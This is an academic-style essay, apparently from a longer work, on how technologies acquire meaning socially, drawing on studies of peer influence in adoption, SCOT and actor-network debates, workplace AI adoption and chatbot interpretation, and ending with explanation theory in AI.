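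use = [(c + bd) / (1 − b)] × (group's average skill) + d × (own skill)

An analyst can estimate d and the number in square brackets, but not b and c separately. If both estimates equal 1, b could be 0.5 and c zero, or b could be zero and c 1. Persuading one employee to use the system more would increase her colleagues' use in the first case but not in the second, though the firm's records would look the same in both.

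In *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) tried to measure how much of the apparent influence between friends comes from their similarity. They followed the adoption of Yahoo! Go, a mobile service launched in July 2007, through an instant-messaging network of 27.4 million people. After five months, the share of adopters among an adopter's contacts was five times as high as among a non-adopter's. Friends were also between 100 and 500 per cent more likely to adopt within two days of each other than if adoption dates were random. Earlier researchers had taken patterns like these as evidence of contagion.

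Aral and his co-authors then matched each person who had an adopter friend with someone who had none but was equally likely to have one, based on 46 characteristics such as age, location, type of phone and the web pages they read. During one early two-week period, people with an adopter friend were about nine times as likely to adopt as people picked at random, but only about three times as likely as their matches. Overall, similarity between friends explained more than half of adoption among people with an adopter friend, so influence explained at most 49.8 per cent. Earlier methods had overestimated influence by 300 to 700 per cent, and the error was largest among the earliest adopters, who resembled each other most.

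The 49.8 per cent is an upper limit because matching removes only the likeness that the researchers could observe. Two people who read the same sports pages on the same phone may still differ in how much they enjoy trying new gadgets, and gadget lovers may befriend each other. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proves that, without strong assumptions, observational network data generally cannot be used to separate influence from likeness or from the direct effect of people's own traits. Such data can therefore set an upper limit on the effect of influence, but showing that influence has any effect requires an experiment or some unusual feature of the data.

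### What one person's use can pass to another

Even when influence is real, it may not involve meaning at all. A colleague who uses a system can affect someone else in at least four ways, and each effect would take a different change to remove.

| What a colleague's use supplies | Example | What would remove the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Information | She sees that the system works | Giving her its performance record directly |
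| Connection | She now has someone to call on it | Letting her reach the same people another way |
| Reputation | She expects others to think better or worse of her for using it | Keeping her use private |
| Shared meaning | She takes over her colleague's idea of what the system is and what it is for | Keeping her away from the conversations in which people form that idea |

Reputation depends on a kind of shared meaning, since others must agree on what using the system implies about a person, but this is narrower than agreeing on what the system is.

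Janet Fulk, a communication scholar, made the best-known attempt to test the constructionist claim directly. In *Social Construction of Communication Technology*, Fulk (1993) studied email among a group of scientists and engineers. She reasoned that if members of a work group build a common understanding of email, people's attitudes and use should follow their group's, and follow it more closely if they are attracted to the group. The results consistently supported both predictions. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, Fulk combined surveys with counts of messages sent and received. People with little attachment to their group tended merely to conform to what it required, and thought email a poorer medium.

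A theory of meaning needs this contrast between people who adopt a group's view and people who only go along with it, because pressure alone would produce conformity without changing anyone's opinion. But Kraut, Rice and colleagues (1998) offer another explanation in *Varieties of Social Influence*. People who are attached to their group may also work more closely with it, and email is more useful to someone whose closest collaborators read it. They would then use it more, and presumably think better of it, even without a shared interpretation. Fulk's groups had also formed before she studied them, so similarities among members and shared settings could account for part of the pattern.

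### Two video telephones in one firm

Kraut and his colleagues had an unusual chance to hold the technology nearly constant. In the early 1990s, two departments of a large research company each developed a desktop video telephone, one called Cruiser and the other MTS. Both ran on the same camera, microphone and monitor and had almost identical features. Employees could use either or both, but a call on one system could not reach someone who used only the other.

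Each system started with about eighteen active users, mostly its developers and their work groups, and both grew at first. Cruiser eventually reached about 80 users, while MTS lost users and had none left by the end of the eighteen-month trial. Many employees who joined late never tried MTS, so experience of its faults cannot explain why it failed.

Kraut and his co-authors predicted how many calls each of 131 people made in a fortnight from what others had done in the fortnight before. A person's job and length of access explained 37 per cent of the variation in Cruiser calls and 20 per cent in MTS calls. Adding the number of people on each system raised these figures to 51 and 45 per cent. Then adding the share of the person's work group on each system left the Cruiser figure at 51 and raised the MTS figure only to 47.

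These numbers fit poorly with Fulk's theory, according to which people make meaning in their work group. The work group had a statistically reliable effect, which was stronger among people who felt closer to their group for Cruiser but not for MTS. But the total number of users had a much larger effect, as we would expect if people wanted a system on which they could reach whomever they needed.

Since the two systems were nearly the same, any shared understanding of video telephones applied equally to both. It could help explain why employees took up video calling, but hardly why they chose Cruiser. Kraut and his co-authors suggest that Cruiser won because its developers put more effort into advertising, recruiting and training, and so attracted enough early users. A head start was not enough, since MTS had reached its first users about two months earlier.

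Meaning is easier to find in how people used the telephone once they had it. In interviews, early users described calling someone, finding themselves on a screen in the middle of a meeting, and not knowing whether to announce themselves, join in or hang up. Work groups gradually settled on rules. For instance, regular partners could look in and wait quietly, but a call to a stranger always counted as an interruption. For 92 per cent of the time, users also left their telephones set to accept every call, partly because they saw everyone else doing so. The equipment didn't require any of this, and people worked it out together. The rules then made the telephone more useful, because a person who knows how to call politely has less reason to avoid calling. For this reason Kraut and his co-authors call the influences of usefulness and norms "empirically entangled" and reject the idea that researchers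 must choose between them.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Historians of the bicycle could not determine whether the outcome would have been different if events had gone differently early on. Salganik, Dodds and Watts answered a question of this kind in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by starting the same music market eight times. On their website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, listened to 48 songs by unknown bands, rated them and could download them. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly divided among eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

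In every world with visible counts, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular than among people who chose independently. The worlds also disagreed about which songs were hits. Both effects grew in a second experiment, in which the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across the screen. Salganik and his colleagues measured a song's quality by its success among independent listeners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

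A follow-up by Salganik and Watts, *Leading the Herd Astray*, illustrates the Thomas theorem. They showed some of the 12,207 participants an inverted popularity ranking, in which the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

Random assignment rules out similarity between people and shared settings as explanations, so these experiments establish that other people's choices can cause a person's choice and can send identical groups in different directions. This strongly supports the constructionist view that the outcome could have been different, but only weakly supports the view that *shared meaning* produced it. The participants never spoke to each other and saw only a number. They may have treated a high count as a sign that a song was good, or just clicked on whatever was at the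 top of the list. Songs are also a favourable case for influence, because a listener loses nothing by downloading a bad one and there is no further test of whether it works.

### What pineapple farmers learned from their neighbours

Farmers lose money when they choose badly. In the Akwapim South district of Ghana, many were switching from maize and cassava, sold in nearby cities, to pineapple for export to Europe. Pineapple needs a lot of fertiliser, and at first nobody knew how much was best. Conley and Udry asked farmers whom they talked to about farming, then recorded what each one planted, used and earned. Because farmers planted at different times, the researchers knew when each farmer's contacts could learn something new from the harvest.

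In their model, a farmer expects a certain profit from each level of fertiliser. When a neighbour harvests, the farmer compares the neighbour's profit with what he expected from that level in those growing conditions. He then follows a simple rule:

He switches to the neighbour's level if (neighbour's profit − expected profit) > c, and otherwise stays where he is.

The threshold c is higher for a farmer with more experience, who has less to learn from one more harvest. If he uses little fertiliser and a neighbour who uses a lot does surprisingly well, he should use more. If a neighbour who uses as little as he does has a surprisingly bad harvest, the farmer should become more likely to change the amount he uses.

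The farmers moved toward levels that had done unexpectedly well for their contacts and away from levels that had done badly, and beginners responded much more than experienced growers. The pattern held after Conley and Udry controlled for the behaviour of nearby farmers, who shared the same rain and soil. When they applied the same method to the traditional mixture of maize and cassava, which everyone already understood, they found no learning from contacts.

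This is the clearest evidence that people can pass on information when they interact. A farmer who only wanted to conform to his group would have copied his contacts whether they made or lost money, and might have copied them for maize as well. But Conley and Udry also found that farmers responded more to veteran farmers and to those of similar wealth. Social position can thus affect whose results a farmer uses, though a rich man's results may also be less relevant to a poor man's farm. Farmers also don't always learn from others. Conley and Udry mention a randomised study by Duflo, Kremer and Robinson in western Kenya, in which information, whether from neighbours or from a farmer's own experience, had little effect on fertiliser use.

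### Colleagues, managers and AI

The most detailed data on AI come from Microsoft. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), all Microsoft employees, studied tens of thousands of the company's engineers. Their adoption analysis covers Copilot CLI, an AI agent that takes typed commands and carries out programming tasks partly on its own. For each week from January to April 2026, they estimated the odds that an engineer who had never used it would try it, given how many colleagues had used it in the previous two weeks. They compared engineers in the same week and broad division, and controlled for rank, years at the company, coding activity and earlier use of AI.

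An engineer's odds of starting to use the tool in a given week were 54 per cent higher when at least a quarter of the people she regularly exchanged code reviews with were using it, and 82 per cent higher when her manager was. They were 216 per cent higher when more than a quarter of her "skip-level peers", the engineers who answer to the same manager's manager, were using it. If an engineer with no skip-level peers using the tool had a 2 per cent chance of starting in a given week, an increase of that size would raise her chance to about 6 per cent.

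Murphy-Hill and his co-authors say that they cannot separate influence from homophily, and that a manager's use of the tool may come with explicit or implicit orders to use it. If use spread mainly through conversation, one would expect code reviewers, who write to each other about their work, to matter at least as much as skip-level peers, who share a senior manager but may hardly know each other. The effect is larger for skip-level peers, which seems more likely to reflect a shared setting, such as a senior manager who promotes the tool or a project that suits it.

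Colleagues also mattered less for continued use than for adoption, at least in two of the three groups. Heavy use among skip-level peers was associated with 66 per cent higher odds that a new user would still be active after the first days, and a manager's use with 22 per cent higher odds. *Safety First* reports a similar pattern. Each one-point rise in psychological safety, roughly an employee's sense that she can take risks at work without punishment, was associated with 30 per cent higher odds of adopting AI tools, but had no reliable link with how often or how long adopters used them. This would make sense if people took up AI partly because of those around them and then judged it by their own results, much as the experienced pineapple growers did.

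Employers seem to have a large effect on adoption, though not through discussion. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reported in 2025 that, among Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI, 83 per cent used chatbots where their employer encouraged it and 47 per cent where it did not. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that most employers in these occupations had chatbot initiatives by then. Encouragement often comes with licences, training and permission, any of which could raise use without changing what workers think a chatbot is. Employers may also encourage AI where it is most useful, which could explain part of the difference.

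Giving out access at random would remove that doubt. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a trial that randomly gave some workers licences for Microsoft's Copilot and compared those who had many close colleagues with licences to those who had few. It tested whether a worker's habits, such as her meetings, change more when colleagues also have the tool. But the workers had only about seven close colleagues each, and even in the well-supplied teams only 37 per cent of those colleagues had licences. The researchers warn that the experiment may have been unable to detect team-level effects.

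### What using AI says about a person

The strongest experiments on AI concern reputation, and in them the social effect often works against adoption. Jessica Reif told PsyPost (*People who use AI may pay a social price*) that she became interested after employees at several organisations said they hesitated to use AI because of the "social dynamics", not the quality of its output. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI rather than from another source, and other participants did judge AI users that way (summarised in Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*). In a hiring task with real payoffs, people who did not use AI hired AI users at a lower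 rate.

The comparison with other kinds of help shows that evaluators attached a particular meaning to AI and were not just marking people down for needing help. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, also kept the work constant. They asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same piece of code, and varied only what the engineers were told about how its author had produced it. Engineers who believed that the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 per cent lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Differences in the code's quality cannot explain the gap, though a reviewer might reasonably think that AI-assisted code reveals less about its author's skill.

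Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, measured whether the penalty stops people using AI, which neither of those experiments did. He hired 450 remote workers in the United States to classify images with AI recommendations, and told them that an evaluator's feedback could earn them a longer contract. He randomly varied whether the evaluator could see how much a worker relied on the AI. When reliance was visible, workers followed the recommendations less often and did the job worse. They feared that relying on AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement.

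Almog designed the experiment so that visibility would not change how workers saw the technology or what they could earn. Both groups had the same tool, so the difference in adoption came from what workers thought the evaluator would infer from their using it. This is a causal effect of social meaning on adoption, and it led workers to act at the expense of the quality of their own work. But workers brought their ideas about that meaning with them, so the experiment shows the effect of an existing meaning but does not show that people built it by interacting.

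Norms can also push the other way. In *Would I regret being different?* (2025), choosing AI made people feel more regret, but less so when the researchers presented AI use as the prevailing norm, and colleagues and supervisors had comparable effects on regret. The same paper cites a 2018 experiment in which seeing others use AI raised adoption more than learning how accurate it was. This is close to a comparison of social influence with information, but other people's use is also some evidence that an algorithm works in practice, which people may still doubt after hearing that it is accurate.

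### A test of shared meaning

To separate shared meaning from information, researchers would have to give everyone the same information and vary who talks to whom. They could recruit a hundred small teams and give each the same AI tool, with a reliable record of how often it is right on that team's kind of task. They would let half the teams discuss the tool, have people in the other half work alone, and keep each person's use private. They would record what each person took the tool to be, such as an assistant, a search engine or a rival, before and after, and then how much that person used it.

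If people pass on only information, discussion should make little difference, because everyone already has the record. If they build meanings together, members of each team that talks should come to agree on what the tool is, different talking teams should reach different answers, and how people use the tool should depend on those answers. Random assignment would prevent similar people from choosing the same team, and the silent teams would show how much people's ideas change without conversation.

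None of the studies above makes this comparison. Salganik and his co-authors ran parallel histories, but participants did not talk to each other, and the study did not record what the songs meant to them. Almog held the tool constant and varied only the audience. Conley and Udry traced the news that passed between farmers but did not ask what pineapple growing meant to them. The Austrian discussion groups on synthetic biology come closest, because they read about the same subject and diverged, but the study had no comparison group without discussion, and participants had nothing to adopt.

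Even a perfect version of the test would count some meaning as information. A neighbour's surprising profit is informative only to a farmer who farms for profit, just as the air tyre's speed mattered to riders who raced. Conley and Udry assume that every farmer in their model wants the highest expected profit, which is reasonable for an export crop. In an office, colleagues may have to agree whether an AI tool is there to save time, improve the work or cut jobs before any of them can say that it has done well.

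## How material properties and power limit which meanings can win

Even if colleagues have to agree what a tool is for before they can judge it, they are not entirely free to choose its purpose. A tool does some things and not others, whatever people call it, and some people have far more say than others over how it is built and described. Constructionists have argued about both limits since the 1980s.

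### What is social about being shot

In 1992 the sociologists Keith Grint and Steve Woolgar argued with Rob Kling, who studied the social side of computing, over where a gun's effects come from. Kling complained that radical constructionists could no longer say what any technology does, and pointed out that it is much harder to kill a platoon of soldiers with a dozen roses than with well-aimed bullets. Grint and Woolgar replied in *Computers, Guns, and Roses* that we know even the plainest effect of a gun through someone's account of it. In their view, witnesses, doctors and pathologists decide that a person is dead and that a bullet was the cause, and they could have decided otherwise.

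Grint and Woolgar are right about how people come to know a gun's effects, but Kling was talking about the effects themselves. If a pathologist mistakes a shooting for a heart attack, the death certificate is wrong, but the bullet still killed the victim. Soldiers who believed that roses were lethal might flee a bouquet, just as a false belief can cause a run on a sound bank, but the roses would not wound them.

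The history of the bump stock shows that interpretation still matters a great deal to what happens with guns. A bump stock lets a semi-automatic rifle, which fires one bullet per pull of the trigger, fire almost as fast as an automatic one. *A Feel for Things* (Abeles, 2020) recounts that the US agency that regulates firearms once ruled that bump stocks were machine-gun parts and ordered their inventor to surrender his inventory. The agency later allowed a version without a spring, then banned bump stocks altogether after a gunman used them in Las Vegas in 2017. The Supreme Court overturned the ban in 2024. Each ruling changed who could legally own the device without changing how fast it fired. Both sides also had to argue from the mechanism, because the law defines a machine gun by what happens when someone pulls the trigger.

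Sellers may prefer explanations that leave out the object. Carrigan (2015), in *the politics of denying causal power to objects*, quotes the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll on a 2010 paper by the American Gaming Association, which represents casinos. The association located gambling addiction "within the individuals" and not in the machines, much as the National Rifle Association does with guns. The casinos blamed individual minds and had no interest in shared meaning, so they were not constructionists. But an analyst who refuses on principle to mention what a slot machine does cannot dispute their explanation.

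### Whether constructionists must deny an external world

Bloor's colleagues in Edinburgh developed the symmetry rule that Pinch and Bijker borrowed. According to Kochan's *Suppressed Subjectivity and Truncated Tradition* (2018), they treated belief in a world outside people's talk as a basic premise of science, including their own, and combined it with relativism about knowledge.

Bloor's treatment of the electron shows how social explanations fit together with an external world. The physicists Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft observed the same phenomena, but Millikan concluded that electrons exist and Ehrenhaft concluded that they do not. Bloor reasoned that their shared observations cannot by themselves explain the disagreement, so the explanation must include the social conditions that guided each man's interpretation. This argument depends on there being an external world, because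 the disagreement would not have been puzzling if the two men had been looking at different things.

Philosophers call the underlying principle underdetermination: the evidence leaves room for more than one theory. It does not follow that the evidence leaves room for every theory. Millikan and Ehrenhaft could disagree about electrons, but neither could have reported whatever he liked about how his apparatus behaved. As Kochan puts it, social factors play a necessary but not a sufficient part. (His own quarrel with the Edinburgh sociologists is that the word "external" pictures the mind as sealed off from the world, which invites sceptics to ask how anyone could know what is outside. He would drop the picture and keep the everyday belief that the world exists.)

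The strong version of SCOT is agnostic about an artefact's real properties but does not deny that they exist. This limits what it can explain. A historian who follows it strictly can report that soldiers regarded bullets as deadly and roses as harmless, but cannot add that the soldiers were right, even though that is the main reason they all agreed.

### Affordances

Hutchby (2001), in *Technologies, Texts and Affordances*, looked for a position between determinism and the view of Grint and Woolgar, who treated a technology as a text that users read in different ways. He borrowed the idea of an affordance from the psychologist James Gibson. In Gibson's example, a hand can grasp an object only if the object has opposite surfaces closer together than the hand's span. An adult may therefore be able to grasp a ball that a baby cannot, even though neither has interpreted it differently. Hutchby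 argued that affordances limit what people can do with an artefact, and therefore how they can interpret it.

He tested this on one of Grint and Woolgar's own cases, which *Bodies, Technologies and Action Possibilities* (Bloomfield, Latham and Vurdubakis, 2010) describes and disputes. During a trial of a new educational computer, the makers asked a volunteer called Ruth to connect a printer while they watched and filmed her. She studied the manual and the machine, failed, and asked for help. The staff found they had given her the lead for an older model, which did not fit the new socket. Ruth was relieved to hear that she was not "being thick".

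Grint and Woolgar had attributed the episode to authority. The staff could speak for the machine, while Ruth was an outsider they had chosen for her ignorance. Hutchby replied that she failed because the plug did not fit. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that any explanation must include the plug, but say it does not explain enough. Ruth kept looking for a connection because people who knew better had assured her it was there, and she doubted herself before doubting them. It also seems that she could not simply look for another lead, as she might have at home.

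Ruth could not connect the printer because of the shape of the plug, but she blamed herself because of the staff's authority. If the staff had been humbler, she might have spotted the mistake sooner, but the plug still would not have fit.

Bloomfield and colleagues also argue against treating affordances as a fixed list that belongs to an object. In 1970 the crew of Apollo 13 had to shelter in their lunar module, where each carbon dioxide filter lasted three men about 13 hours. The spare filters from the command module were square, and the sockets in the lunar module were round. Engineers on the ground worked out how to join them with suit hoses, cardboard covers, plastic bags and tape, and radioed the instructions to the crew. The square filters could not clean the air in the lunar module until people combined them with these other things.

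This is a good argument against inferring an object's uses from its shape. It also shows that the physical limit was firm, since the crew could not make the square filter fit by thinking of it as round, and they would have died if the adaptor had leaked.

Pinch made a similar objection to affordances. *Trevor Pinch's legacy for media studies* (Tosoni, 2023) describes his study with Shay David of 50,000 Amazon reviews, about 1 per cent of which were copies of other reviews. People had posted the copies to promote a product, attack a rival, build a reputation as a reviewer, or send a message to a favourite artist. Pinch and David concluded that what a technology is good for is itself a social construction. Their evidence shows that users can go well beyond the designers' intentions, but all of these uses relied on Amazon displaying a review to anyone who looks up the product, a property of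 the site that the users had not invented.

Constructionists have been wary of properties like these. Leonardi and Barley (2008) observe that researchers on information technology keep reminding readers that technologies, despite their materiality, are products of negotiation, human agency and personal interest. They trace this habit to a confusion between materialism and determinism. Whether causes are physical or mental is a separate question from whether people have any choice. Late Victorian ideas of decency were not physical, yet they left a woman who wanted to ride a high-wheeler very little choice. A car engine is entirely physical, and it gave farmers new choices. In a later review, *What's Under Construction Here?* (2010), Leonardi and Barley sorted constructionist studies of technology at work into five kinds, according to whether they deal with perception, interpretation, appropriation,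 enactment or alignment. They concluded that the field as a whole had paid too little attention to power and to what technologies are made of.

### Who gets a say

Critics raised the problem of power soon after SCOT appeared. In 1986, Stewart Russell wrote that an explanation of technical change must show both what groups think about an artefact and "what they are able to do about it". He argued that groups differ in knowledge and power, and therefore in their ability to act on what they think.

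According to STS Infrastructures' *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology*, Pinch and Bijker replied that they had "no serious quarrel" with Russell's general approach, and pointed out that a relevant social group can consist of people who use an artefact, support it, reject it or suffer from it. This answers a complaint that SCOT leaves people out, whereas Russell had asked about groups' capacity to influence the outcome. The anti-cyclists who threw stones at the Reverend Meadows White were a relevant group, but listing them does not explain why their view of the bicycle lost. By 1996 Pinch conceded that critics of SCOT's silence on power "have a point", though he attributed the silence to the choice of early cases rather than to the approach itself.

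The political theorist Langdon Winner criticized constructionism more harshly in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1991). Brey condenses the essay into four charges: constructionists ignore the consequences of technical choices, study the groups that shape a technology but overlook those shut out of the process, miss deeper cultural and economic causes, and refuse to take a moral position. Brey sees most of these charges as complaints about narrow scope, since a sociologist can explain a design without judging its effects.

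That defence works for consequences and morals but not, I think, for the missing groups.

If a group was excluded from the design process but would have changed the design, its exclusion is one of the causes of that design. A historian who leaves this out explains the outcome wrongly.

Eduard Aibar defended the constructionists in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*. He argued that researchers can use ideas such as the technological frame to identify decisions that never reach the agenda, because a frame determines what its members fail to consider. This may help explain what designers overlook, but it is less useful for studying people the designers never met.

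*Do not despair* (Bijker, 1990) gives an example from the Oakland motorway that collapsed in 1989. During a live television broadcast, a man stood up and accused a panel of experts. He lived beside the road and had been the first to help the people trapped in their cars, but nobody had come to ask him about it. "You always drive by, looking down upon us", he said. He had presumably had an opinion of the motorway for years, but he was in the same room as the people who ran it only after the earthquake.

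### Resources, access and rules

Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman set out the fullest remedy in *The Social Construction of Technology*. They begin with Bijker's method for finding groups, in which the researcher asks a few participants who else matters, then asks those people, and so on. This method will probably miss excluded groups, because the people inside may never think of them. Klein and Kleinman would have the researcher start with a list of what is known to give groups influence and look for groups that lacked it.

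Many designs take shape in forums such as committees and conferences, so a group's influence depends partly on whether it is allowed to attend. The forum's rules for making decisions also matter. In American weapons procurement, for example, so many groups can demand changes throughout development that project managers keep adding features and the design never seems to reach closure. Concentration matters too, because a few large firms can organise more easily than millions of customers who each have little at stake. Groups also differ in their resources.

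| Resource | What it allows a group to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Buy the product, advertise it or pay for its development | Labourers could not afford some early bicycles, so makers did not design for them |
| Political | Change laws and public spending | Cyclists lobbied Parliament for better roads |
| Cultural | Appeal to what most people already take for granted | Victorian propriety counted against women on high-wheelers |
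| Technological | Tie the new artefact to a popular or unpopular older one | Critics of synthetic meat compared it to GM food |

This list helps to explain why householders had no say in what the fluorescent lamp was for. Klein and Kleinman point to Bijker's passing remark that nobody informed the public. Two concentrated industries controlled who came to the meeting at Nela Park. The lamp makers also knew that they could not promote any kind of lighting without the electricity companies, so they gave way. Calling the result a consensus about what the lamp meant is therefore misleading.

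Klein and Kleinman reinterpret existing histories without presenting a new case, and they say the empirical work remains to be done. The main danger in that work is circularity. If a historian decides that a group was powerful because it won, power cannot explain why it won. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring money, patents and committee seats before the outcome is known. Cultural resources are harder to measure in advance, and they can lead to exceptions to the prediction that concentrated industries win. Opponents of biotechnology were dispersed and had less money than the companies, but they drew effectively on common ideas about food and nature, as the 1.2 million signatures in Austria suggest.

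### Robert Moses's bridges

The best-known example of power built into an object comes from Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986). Winner accepts that looking for the social origins of technology is a useful corrective, but says that "taken literally, it suggests that technical things do not matter at all". His counterexample is the Long Island parkways of Robert Moses, who for decades controlled much of New York's public building. The parkways have unusually low bridges, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses were twelve feet high. Winner, following Robert Caro's biography of Moses, says that Moses specified the low bridges to keep out buses, and so to keep poor and Black New Yorkers without cars away from his park at Jones Beach.

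The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed the story about Moses's bridges in 1999. He pointed out that commercial traffic, including buses, was banned from the parkways anyway, and that people could reach the beach by other roads. Woolgar and Geoff Cooper then called the story an urban legend that nobody can settle, because both the bridges and Moses's motives allow endless retelling. In *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), Joerges objected to being cast as someone who had the true version. His point, he wrote, was that the power of things lies "in the words of those who speak for them", not in their material form.

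A twelve-foot bus cannot fit under a nine-foot bridge, however people describe the bridge. Whether the bridges kept anyone from the beach, though, depends on the law. While buses were banned, the bridges made little difference, and Joerges is right that the authority of those who made the rule kept people out. The bridges would matter if someone repealed the ban. Caro's main witness, a former aide of Moses, gave this as the reason for the low bridges, since a later government can easily change a law but will not readily tear down a bridge.

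Woolgar and Cooper's case is strongest on Moses's intention, because the evidence of what he intended rests largely on one aide's memory. Measurement helps a little even here. In 2017 the planning historian Thomas Campanella compared bridges and found that those on Moses's Southern State Parkway averaged about 108 inches of clearance, against more than 120 on comparable parkways north of the city. Low bridges were normal on such roads, but Moses's were lower, which fits Caro's story without proving it.

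Nobody in the dispute doubts that Moses made the decisions. Winner's critics weakened his claim that the bridges alone excluded people, but not his broader complaint, since bus passengers had no say in the height of the bridges or the rules of the road.

### When things count as participants

The actor-network theory of Latour and his colleagues offers a way to explain a technology without choosing between the object itself, such as a bridge, and the people who interpret it. Its followers describe a technology as a network of people, devices and natural forces that hold one another in place. They call anything that makes a difference to the network an "actant", whether or not it is human. They also extend Bloor's symmetry rule to cover both people and things, an approach they call generalised symmetry.

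Latour illustrates this with a hydraulic door closer. A building's owner who wants the door shut can put up a notice, hire a porter, or fit a spring and piston. The closer does the porter's job, but unlike a porter, it requires visitors to be strong enough to push against it, which small children and frail people may not be. Latour calls such built-in expectations about users a script. Moses's bridges also have a script, the expectation that visitors will come by car.

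Latour's view undermines the way SCOT uses social groups. Pinch and Bijker begin with people who share a meaning and use them to explain the artefact. For Latour, the sporting cyclists of the 1880s were a group partly because they had high-wheelers, tracks, clubs and race results. Without the machine, there would have been no such group to interpret it. The historian therefore has to explain the group and cannot start from it. In *Material Parts in Social Structures*, Elder-Vass gives a more cautious version of this argument. He argues that many social entities consist of people and objects, and that both contribute to what the whole can do.

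Taylor (2005) objects to generalised symmetry because calling everything an actant reduces people and things to a lowest common denominator and dulls the analysis of human purposes. The difference between people and things matters for any theory of meaning. The door closer affects a frail visitor, but it has no view of her as she does of it. Things can therefore be causes in the history of a technology without belonging to a relevant social group, since a group consists of people who interpret. A chatbot is a harder case because it can take part in conversations about what it is.

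### What a chatbot can mean, and who decides

In *The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology*, Figueroa-Torres (2024) applies Pinch and Bijker's ideas to chatbots and finds that chatbots are objects of research in the laboratory, business tools in the market, and partners in private life for people seeking emotional support. All three roles have existed for some time. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist with simple rules, began as a laboratory experiment, and people's responses to it turned Weizenbaum into a critic of AI.

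Tests of chatbots rule out some interpretations of them. In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 out of 42, a gold-medal mark, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems. That result rules out the idea that a chatbot only looks up or rearranges existing text, which people may have in mind when they call it a search engine. In a study that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of about 3,000 answers that four leading assistants gave to questions about the news, so a chatbot is not a reference work that needs no checking.

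A technology's abilities rule out much less when people are interpreting their relationship with it. No test score can show that a chatbot is not somebody's friend, assistant or rival, because those words describe what people do with it and expect of it. The one interpretation of this kind that is plainly false is that the user is talking to a human, and conversation does not reliably correct it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once, then say which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a persona, 73 per cent of the time, and ELIZA 23 per cent.

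A California law signed in October 2025 requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours. The law can make it harder to mistake a chatbot for a person, but a teenager can read the reminder and still regard the chatbot as a friend.

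Courts can also fix what a technology means. After a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had become attached to a chatbot took his own life, his mother sued its maker, Character Technologies. The company argued that the chatbot's output was speech, which the US constitution protects. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this at that early stage and let claims that treated the app as a defective product go ahead. Whether it was speech or a product mattered greatly to both sides, but users had no say in the decision. The companies she sued agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the question.

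The developer has the most direct power, because it can change the artefact after people have settled what it means to them. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had come to think of GPT-4o as a companion, and they protested. OpenAI brought it back within days for paying subscribers, then withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. OpenAI could do this because GPT-4o ran on its computers, whereas the farmers who ran saws and washing machines from their cars had the cars themselves and could go on using them that way whatever Ford thought.

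## How an explanation is built between two parties

Companies and courts decide a good deal about what a chatbot is, but a person who wants to know why a system refused her a loan usually has to find out in a single exchange with a bank clerk or the system itself. The claim that people come to understand technology through interaction is easier to test in such exchanges, because only two parties are involved and researchers can record everything they tell each other.

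The usual starting point is the psychologist Denis Hilton's 1990 statement that "someone explains something to someone." One person can work out a cause alone, but explaining requires an explainer, an explainee, and a thing to explain (the explanandum). Hilton described two stages, in which the explainer diagnoses why the event happened and then presents the result to the explainee to fill a gap in that person's knowledge. A correct diagnosis can therefore make a poor explanation if it tells the explainee what she already knew or answers a question she didn't ask.

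Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought the idea that an explanation is built between two parties to AI researchers, along with findings from more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He thought that most people who build explainable AI rely on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, even though those who understand a system best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

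### What people ask for when they ask why

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some other outcome, which Miller calls the foil. He imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If a user asks why it labelled a picture a spider and not a beetle, a good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If she asks why another picture shows a fly and not a beetle, the number of legs doesn't help, because both have six. A good answer is then that, in this program's simple scheme, flies have five eyes and beetles have two.

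People also expect explanations to be selective. Any event has a practically endless chain of causes, and explainers pick one or two. Miller describes an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues which shows that the choice depends on the listener. Participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to someone else. Some believed this person already knew about George's character, and others believed the person knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to mention whatever they thought the listener didn't know. This is good evidence for Hilton's second stage, because the facts stayed the same and only the listener's presumed knowledge changed.

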